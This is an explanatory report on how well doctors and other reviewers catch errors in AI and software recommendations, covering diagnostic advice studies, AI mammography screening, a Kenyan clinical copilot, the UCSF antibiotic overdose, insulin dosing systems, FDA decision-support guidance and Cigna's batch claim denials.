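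The control group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, shown to set the doctors' expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or almost too small to matter. The team tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light probably helped more, because a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which three cases are wrong.

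The errors were fairly easy for the three rating models to spot. The researchers had written them into ChatGPT's answers, so another model could find them by working through the case itself. If a misleading case leads ChatGPT to make an error of its own, the rating models may make the same error and show a green light. Doctors who had learned to trust the light might then check less than they would without it.

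### Doctors who did not learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors lose faith in a bad AI system when their patients don't respond as it predicts. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was false, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

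In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

The label had partly caused the outcomes that seemed to confirm it. At the recovery rates the researchers had programmed, about 65% of the "high" patients and about 48% of the "low" patients would have recovered, simply because physicians had treated more of the "high" group. A physician who compared the groups without allowing for treatment would have thought the AI was right.

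The second experiment, with 118 physicians, ruled out that explanation. The drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability measurably affected how they treated patients. The team had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in a version that did not attribute the classification to an AI. That also fits the reply to the Lahore trial, since people seem to defer to an official-looking label whoever issued it.

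Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may be reasonable. Physicians are trained to work within established classifications, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease or how the system had been tested. The researchers recruited them online and relied on their word that they were doctors. The final ratings are harder to excuse, because participants could have worked out the answer from the recoveries alone.

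Direct feedback may work better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students talked to AI assistants with good, mixed or bad records. Students who received feedback after each conversation came to rely more on the assistants with better records. The bad assistants persuaded another 128 students, who received no feedback, about as easily as the good ones did. The physicians had to work out the AI's record from 60 noisy recoveries. Doctors who review prescriptions usually have even less to go on, because they may never hear how the patient fared.

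### A catch rate from dermatology

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that an AI system made on its own. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

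Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper does not state a catch rate, but its counts are enough to work one out.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The catch rate was therefore 34%, though allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 25% to 44%. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had already chosen a wrong answer without CORA, and the final answer was still wrong in all 44. The false override rate was 10%, because the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right.

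The physicians' final answers contained 128 errors, compared with 92 if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. Their review prevented 31 errors and added 67, so sign-off is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 2.2 times the harm of a wrong override, even before counting the physicians' time. A dangerous drug interaction could easily meet that condition, but a choice between two similar creams probably would not.

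Chanda and colleagues use a narrower measure, which is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when CORA was wrong. Physicians did so in 64.6% of 48 such decisions. Chanda and colleagues reasonably conclude that physicians did not simply defer to CORA, since blind deference would have brought this figure close to zero.

Physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the passages CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions if they judged that no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. They often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. They also accepted correct advice more often when they thought a passage supported it (77% versus 34%).

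These subgroups are small, and physicians who were already inclined to switch may have judged the citations more generously. The result is still a warning for hospitals that rely on citations to make review easier, because a reviewer who reads only the evidence the system selected has not checked the recommendation independently.

### Radiologists who read with AI

Breast screening provides evidence from many more real patients. Many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

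*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists and the AI both missed. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. The AI-supported programme detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, it also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for most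 women but did not test dropping both.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI software tagged some examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. When it rated an examination highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

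The software showed this alert 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. Those second looks led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. The second radiologist might have found some of them anyway. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and women in the AI group were not recalled more often. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

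Examinations that the AI tagged "normal" required the opposite skill, finding cancers that the AI had missed. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the software made the same assessment but radiologists could not see it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, but the difference is only just larger than chance would explain. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus meeting, which does not look like careless reading.

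At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist would need about 1,680 hours to read all the tagged examinations, or 84 hours for each of those 20 cancers. The programme also recalled 1,905 women from that group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that leaving the tagged examinations unread would still have put detection 16.7% above the control group and cut recalls by 15%. Supporters of full review can answer that 20 women had a cancer that the software alone would have missed.

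Other researchers hid the AI's result from the two radiologists who first read each examination, so they could not copy it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD. The AI served as a third reader, and any examination it scored above a set risk level went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had passed it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

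### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI in a similar way. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat people independently, much as nurse practitioners do. The officer makes every decision, but a program called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green light if it finds no problems, yellow for a small problem and red for a critical one.

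WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Penda's earlier rule-based system struggled with the variety of cases its clinicians see, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the newer system, AI Consult, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI made the underlying model and was a partner in the study.

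The main weakness was that officers ignored the alerts, a familiar problem with hospital warnings about drug doses. Sofi writes in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that they ignored over 35% of critical warnings at first, until managers began to track ignored alerts and coach staff. Two patients who died during the study might have survived if staff had followed the alerts, and in one of these cases staff had ignored several red alerts.

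A randomised trial followed, with more than 9,600 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that officers with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients did not measurably benefit. ReachMD gives the rate of treatment failure, such as death or unresolved symptoms, as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while WEMU reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Statistical adjustment probably explains why one report shows an increase and the other a decrease. Failures were too rare for the trial to show whether the tool affects them. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, estimates that showing this would take about 139,000 people.

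An AI that checks a clinician's decisions does less harm when it fails than one whose advice the clinician has to check. If it misses a mistake, the patient gets the care they would have had without it, unless its green light made the clinician less careful. If it raises a false alarm, the clinician loses some time and may drop a good plan. But this design doesn't save clinicians time, so it does little for a health service that wants AI because it has too few doctors. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

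### People and AI together or apart

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Epocrates summarises the result as showing that pairing helped only when people alone outperformed the model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) that giving physicians access to a language model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources.

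Newer models have made doctors more accurate without changing the pattern much. With CORA's help, the dermatology physicians' accuracy rose 12 points to 83%, still below CORA's own 87.5%. Epocrates concludes that a physician's supervision may sometimes lower accuracy. It also notes that people discount algorithmic advice in 75% of the studies on the subject, and that experts discount it most.

The screening results were the opposite of those in the vignette studies, possibly because the work was divided differently. In the vignette studies, one person chose between their own answer and the AI's, so they could do better than the AI only if they could tell when it was wrong. In the German programme, the AI flagged images that a radiologist had already passed. The radiologist then looked again at one marked area, which is easier than judging which of two diagnoses is right.

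These averages also don't reflect how serious the errors are, and none of the experiments was large enough to measure catch rates for rare, severe errors separately.

### What changes the catch rate

Doctors are more independent if they decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers at Columbia University found that people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the effect even among physicians, particularly when an explanation came first. Committing to an answer doesn't seem to make doctors stubborn. In an earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues, 50 US physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain and were willing to change their answers after advice from GPT-4. But doctors who decide first must do the whole task every time, which removes much of the saving that made the software attractive.

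Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they spend more time, though none of these studies varied time deliberately. The German radiologists took a median of 99 seconds over examinations where the safety net was triggered and 16 seconds over those tagged as normal. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect. Some of the difference would exist anyway, because harder cases take longer. A reviewer with hundreds of renewals in a queue cannot spend even two minutes on each.

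Expertise partly protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
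|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost identically when the AI is right, so a hospital that judged its reviewers on ordinary cases would not learn which of them to trust when the AI is wrong. General medical training also does not replace knowledge of the specific disease. In the Spanish team's experiments, physicians facing an unfamiliar disease made the same mistakes as the internet users.

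Reviewers also need information that the AI did not have. Njeri could listen to the baby's heart, but a doctor reviewing a renewal in Utah usually has no such advantage. This factor has the least direct evidence, because none of these trials gave extra information to only some of the doctors. A simple trial could test it by having two groups of doctors review the same renewals, with only one group able to open the patients' full records.

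The rarity of errors probably matters most when applying these numbers. Half the recommendations were wrong for the doctors who received flawed advice in Lahore, 30% in the later part of the Dratsch experiment and 12.5% in the CORA study. A system that a hospital would buy might be wrong in 2% of cases. Lijo's model predicts that catch rates fall as errors become rarer, so they may be lower in routine work than in experiments. Rarity also makes the catch rate harder to measure. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 385 errors, and at a 2% error rate a hospital would have to check more than 19,000 recommendations independently to find that many.

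Fear of losing a malpractice suit may lead doctors to accept more AI recommendations, including wrong ones. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose such a suit.

### From written cases to the clinic

Some differences between vignettes and practice raise the catch rate, and others lower it. The Lahore physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, no interruptions and all the relevant information on the page, while many doctors who approve refill requests have far less time. But no patient would suffer if the Lahore physicians were wrong, and they could not phone anyone, order a test or wait a day to see whether the symptoms changed.

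One randomised trial in real clinics found less copying than the experiments would suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of specialists who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessment wholesale, but the trial gives no catch rate because the researchers did not examine how doctors responded to errors.

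Doctors in practice also reject advice too readily. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or similar biases in ten of them, but in other studies clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the system was performing as well as could reasonably be expected. The ignored red lights in Nairobi are another example of this problem, which researchers cannot measure with vignettes that contain only wrong advice.

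Gan and Gan recommend planting errors in live work. This would avoid the artificial setting, but someone who knows which orders are false, such as a pharmacist, would have to stop any that the doctor approves before they reach a patient. The doctors would need to know that such tests take place, though not when, and knowing this would make them more careful.

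## Drug doses: hospital order checks and automated insulin pumps

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one, after a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had all handled the order. Most drugs have a known normal dose range, which should make a wrong dose easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis. Automated insulin pumps change the dose of a dangerous drug every few minutes without any clinician's approval. In trials, people who used them spent more of the day at a safe glucose level than people on standard treatment.

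### The overdose at UCSF

The boy had a rare genetic disease and took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day at home. He came to UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* and retells the story in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

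According to *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015), a review of Wachter's book, the pharmacist told the resident doctor to change her first order to 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the software had kept the first order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The new order therefore came to one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed, or about 6,160 mg. Wachter usually rounds the number of tablets to 39, but The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) also gives 38½.

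The software warned the doctor of an overdose, and she dismissed the warning. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. The order then went to the pharmacist, who dismissed a warning too. He had to sign off on every medication order for the children's wards before it reached a nurse, according to *The Pharmacist*, a book extract published by O'Reilly. He shared a room the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists and was handling warnings about many other drugs at the time. Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* reports that UCSF's system produced 30,000 pop-up alerts a month for doctors and 160,000 for pharmacists. The pharmacist had also just asked for a dose of 160 mg, so an order with 160 in it probably looked like the one he was expecting.

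A $7 million robot packed the tablets. Wachter told Lean Blog that under the old system, a technician would have poured them from a jar and probably stopped halfway to ask what was going on. The hospital had never counted the technician as a safety check, so it could easily overlook the loss of that check when the robot took over.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. EyeWorld reports that she had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a drip. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) recounts that she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the first tablet's barcode. The scanner compares the tablet with the order, which was for 38½ tablets, so it confirmed the drug and required the rest. The boy swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure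 and stopped breathing. He recovered after about an extra week in intensive care, and the hospital fired nobody.

Several checks protect a patient well only if they are independent. If five people each catch 60% of errors and judge separately, about 1% of errors get past all of them (0.4⁵). If the later checks repeat the first, 40% get through. At UCSF the robot and the scanner both worked from the faulty order. The nurse assumed a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, which made her less likely to question it.

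Wachter still thinks computers make medicine safer overall. AHRQ agrees that electronic ordering markedly reduces prescribing errors, but credits this largely to standard doses, decision support and the end of illegible handwriting. It finds alerts only modestly effective.

### How often clinicians dismiss warnings

Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of those alerts clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system.

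An override is often the right decision. AHRQ summarises a study of one hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Almost all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidneys or age were not. A hospital that looked only at the total number of overrides would miss this difference. Clinicians had apparently learned to dismiss warnings in general, including those they should have heeded.

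The form of the warning seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at each of three levels stopped a prescription at one specialist hospital.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
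| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The hospital handled most alerts about dose and quantity as warnings, so many of those prescriptions went ahead. Some were probably correct, and the mandatory alerts probably concerned clearer dangers, so the alert level may not explain the whole difference. But the UCSF order was about 38 times the usual dose. A mandatory stop on orders above, say, ten times the usual maximum would have caught it and would rarely interrupt anyone.

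Hospitals already use such limits on the pumps that deliver drugs into a vein. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions and found that staff used the dose-checking software for 96.1% of them. For the other 542,051, they used the pump's basic mode, which bypasses the software.

Clinicians are also more receptive to alerts specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 96% for everyone else. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could keep taking it. That is sometimes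 sensible, but past tolerance does not rule out harm at a higher dose or over a longer period.

A pharmacist who checks every order may still miss most of the errors. Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues found errors in 16.5% of chemotherapy orders for children at a Mexican hospital (*Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*). Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that arose in prescriptions. That figure includes everyone who handled the order after the doctor, so any pharmacists who checked it caught no more than that. Chemotherapy is unusually complicated and this was a single hospital, so the interception rate may be much higher elsewhere. At UCSF, the pharmacist did catch a problem with the boy's first order, which is why the doctor entered a second one.

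### AI systems that propose the dose

The warnings above flag a dose that a doctor has already chosen. Newer systems propose the dose, and a doctor accepts or changes it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They then saw an AI system's recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe, and could revise their choice, which they did in 105 of 228 decisions (46%).

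That share also counts physicians who followed unsafe advice, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught it. The physicians' first doses varied widely even though they all had the same information. Where experts disagree this much, a reviewer has no clear standard for rejecting a recommendation unless it is extreme. The physicians who missed the largest number of unsafe recommendations had chosen first doses further from the group's average, but the link was not statistically significant, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose reviewers.

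The best evidence from real patients concerns insulin. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* describes a randomised trial in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. An AI system recommended insulin doses for one group, and senior endocrinologists (hormone and diabetes specialists) chose them for the other. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that, over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the endocrinologists' group. The difference of 2.7 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), but the trial showed that the AI system was not meaningfully worse. It reported no cases of severely high or low blood glucose.

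Physicians "widely accepted" the system's advice in that trial, so the good result came mostly from the software, and the physicians' approval may have added little. A hospital still shouldn't drop the approval on this evidence, because a clean record this short can't rule out rare, dangerous recommendations.

A doctor who overrides a good dosing system may make the dose worse. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* compared hourly insulin doses from an AI model, and the doses clinicians had given, with reference doses from two senior endocrinologists who could see each patient's whole record, including what happened next. At the hospital that supplied the model's data, the model's doses differed from the reference doses by an average of 0.9 units and the clinicians' by 1.97. On data from elsewhere, the gap was smaller, at 1.90 units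 for the model and 2.24 for the clinicians. No patients received the model's doses, so the comparison shows only how closely the model matched the experts.

General-purpose chatbots look riskier. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *Oral Concurrent Session 2*, a set of conference abstracts, entered the records of 60 pregnant women with diabetes into ChatGPT. On average, it recommended a starting insulin dose 13.3 units a day higher than their clinicians had prescribed. Some of the gap may be due to caution, because clinicians often start low and increase the dose. But too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, so a reviewer who lowers the dose is likely to be useful here.

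Reviewers may also know things the system leaves out. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, 12 general practitioners and 12 specialists judged AI treatment advice that departed from guidelines. Some general practitioners thought a proposed drug change was medically sound, but others objected to its cost and side effects.

### How an automated insulin pump works

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. Too little insulin damages the body over time, and too much can cause a seizure or death. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump that the patient wears, with software that adjusts the dose. Its control loop has four steps:

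1. The sensor estimates glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. The software forecasts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that is still working.
3. It compares the forecast with a target range.
4. The pump gives slightly more insulin, slightly less or none, and the next reading shows the effect.

Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It keeps the patient's usual background rate if the forecast is between about 112 and 160 mg/dL, gives more insulin above that range and less below it, and stops background insulin if the forecast is under 70. If the forecast is above 180, it can add a correction dose. For someone on 1 unit an hour, each five-minute step delivers about 0.08 units, so an error in one step does little harm.

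The clinician prescribes the system and sets it up with the patient. The settings include the background insulin rate for each part of the day, how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers and how much one unit lowers glucose. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the patient still enters the carbohydrates in each meal. At appointments, clinicians can look at several weeks of readings and adjust the settings. They therefore approve the rules that produce the doses and review the results afterward.

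Control-IQ also has built-in limits. It gives at most one automatic correction an hour, and only 60% of the amount the patient's settings would suggest. If the pump loses the sensor's signal, it returns to the preset background rate. These limits matter because nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. They also protect against the loop's main weakness, which is that if the sensor reads too high for several hours, every later decision relies on the wrong number. The UCSF barcode scanner had a similar weakness.

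Clinicians could not, in practice, approve every dose. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for one patient. A clinician with 100 such patients would face 28,800 decisions a day, which would take 80 hours at ten seconds each. The reviewer would usually have only the readings that the software had already used, and if an approval took half an hour, six newer readings would have arrived. By the earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile, each approval could prevent very little harm, while the delay would ruin the treatment.

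### What the insulin trials found

These trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial by Wadwa and colleagues with 102 children aged 2 to 5. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% in children who used Control-IQ, and from 54.9% to 55.9% in those on standard care with a glucose sensor. The adjusted difference between the groups was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day. Both groups had sensors, so the automated dosing probably explains most of the difference.

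*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials with 624 patients and found the largest gain, 18 points, overnight, when patients and their doctors are unlikely to be watching. People with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, also benefit. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 786 people and found a gain of 22 points, or more than five hours a day.

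Some systems also work without the patient entering meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of one such system in 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with their usual insulin, and they spent no more time with low glucose. One person had an episode of severe low glucose during the automated period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time. Patients using these systems still need a plan for when automated dosing stops.

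The trials provide less evidence about severe lows, which leave a person needing someone else's help. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* compared an older automated pump with injections at 32 centres. Among people with low starting glucose levels, the pump cut the time spent below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points. The rate of severe lows on the pump was 1.82 per 100 patient-years. With 129 people using pumps for six months, that is about one event, far too few for a useful comparison. The safety case for automated pumps therefore rests mainly on less time spent low, which should make severe lows rarer, and not on a proven drop in severe lows.

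### The FDA's independent-review test

US law makes a professional's ability to review a recommendation part of the test for whether software needs the FDA's oversight. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision software for health professionals, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains. To escape device regulation, the software must meet four conditions:

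- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

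The guidance defines a health professional as a person licensed, registered or certified by a public body, including nurses and pharmacists. The FDA therefore exempts the software on the assumption that one of these professionals will catch its mistakes.

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the data the software needs, explain in plain language how the developers built and tested it, and show the professional which facts about the patient led to the recommendation and which were missing. The guidance compares two programs that rank treatments by the results of past studies. The one for cancer drugs passes because it provides the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient, while the one for depression does neither and fails.

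The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Software may therefore use a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics to suggest one antibiotic without FDA review, but not if it also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection.

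The FDA does not consider professionals able to review urgent recommendations independently, because they are unlikely to have time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth in January, but left "time critical" undefined. In the guidance's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours cannot. The guidance classifies an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device.

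A program that flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug, can fall outside the FDA's device regulations. Those regulations do cover a program that uses the digoxin level in a patient's blood to recommend an antidote, because it directs treatment in an urgent situation. Software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient is also a device, since the user isn't a health professional and the decision is urgent. An automated insulin pump therefore has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, while a program that helps a doctor choose among blood pressure drugs may need no FDA review.

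The guidance gives no example of software that suggests a dose of a drug such as warfarin to a doctor. A single suggested dose looks like a directive, and more than one dose is usually reasonable, so the exception for cases with only one appropriate option may not apply. A developer could offer a range of doses with the reasons for each, but a busy doctor might choose the first one listed.

The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for its caution about urgent decisions, citing a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for the claim that the bias grows under time pressure. In the more recent trials of diagnostic advice, doctors followed wrong recommendations even when they had several minutes for each case. This suggests that the FDA may be too lenient toward software for unhurried decisions.

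The test is whether a professional could check the recommendation. The UCSF pharmacist could have, because the order showed the dose, the software displayed a warning, and he knew the drug. Under the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth condition. A developer of dosing software could make this testing more demanding by copying the intensive care simulation, giving clinicians a mix of safe and unsafe doses under realistic time pressure and counting how many unsafe doses they stop.

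## Insurance denials that a licensed doctor must review

Many American states require a doctor to review a case before a health insurer can refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary. The doctor usually works for the insurer, and a large insurer may issue hundreds of thousands of these refusals in a few months. Internal records from one company show that its doctors spent little time on each.

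### How software flags a request

Insurers check care at two points. Under prior authorisation, a doctor's office asks for approval before treating the patient. In claims review, the insurer decides afterwards whether to pay the bill. In both, software can compare the request with the insurer's coverage policy, which sets out the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment. Some newer tools instead forecast how much care a patient should need. The software can approve a request that fits, and it flags the rest for a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer.

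State regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply their own expertise. If the doctor catches a wrong recommendation to refuse care, their employer has to pay for that care.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna staff listed tests and the diagnoses that justified each one. When a claim paired a test with a diagnosis not listed for that test, the system marked it for denial, and a medical director signed off on the denials electronically in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

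According to the company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, and Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many they had cleared.

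Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. The second doctor apparently looked at his records and still got it wrong, so giving reviewers more time would not have been enough to fix this case.

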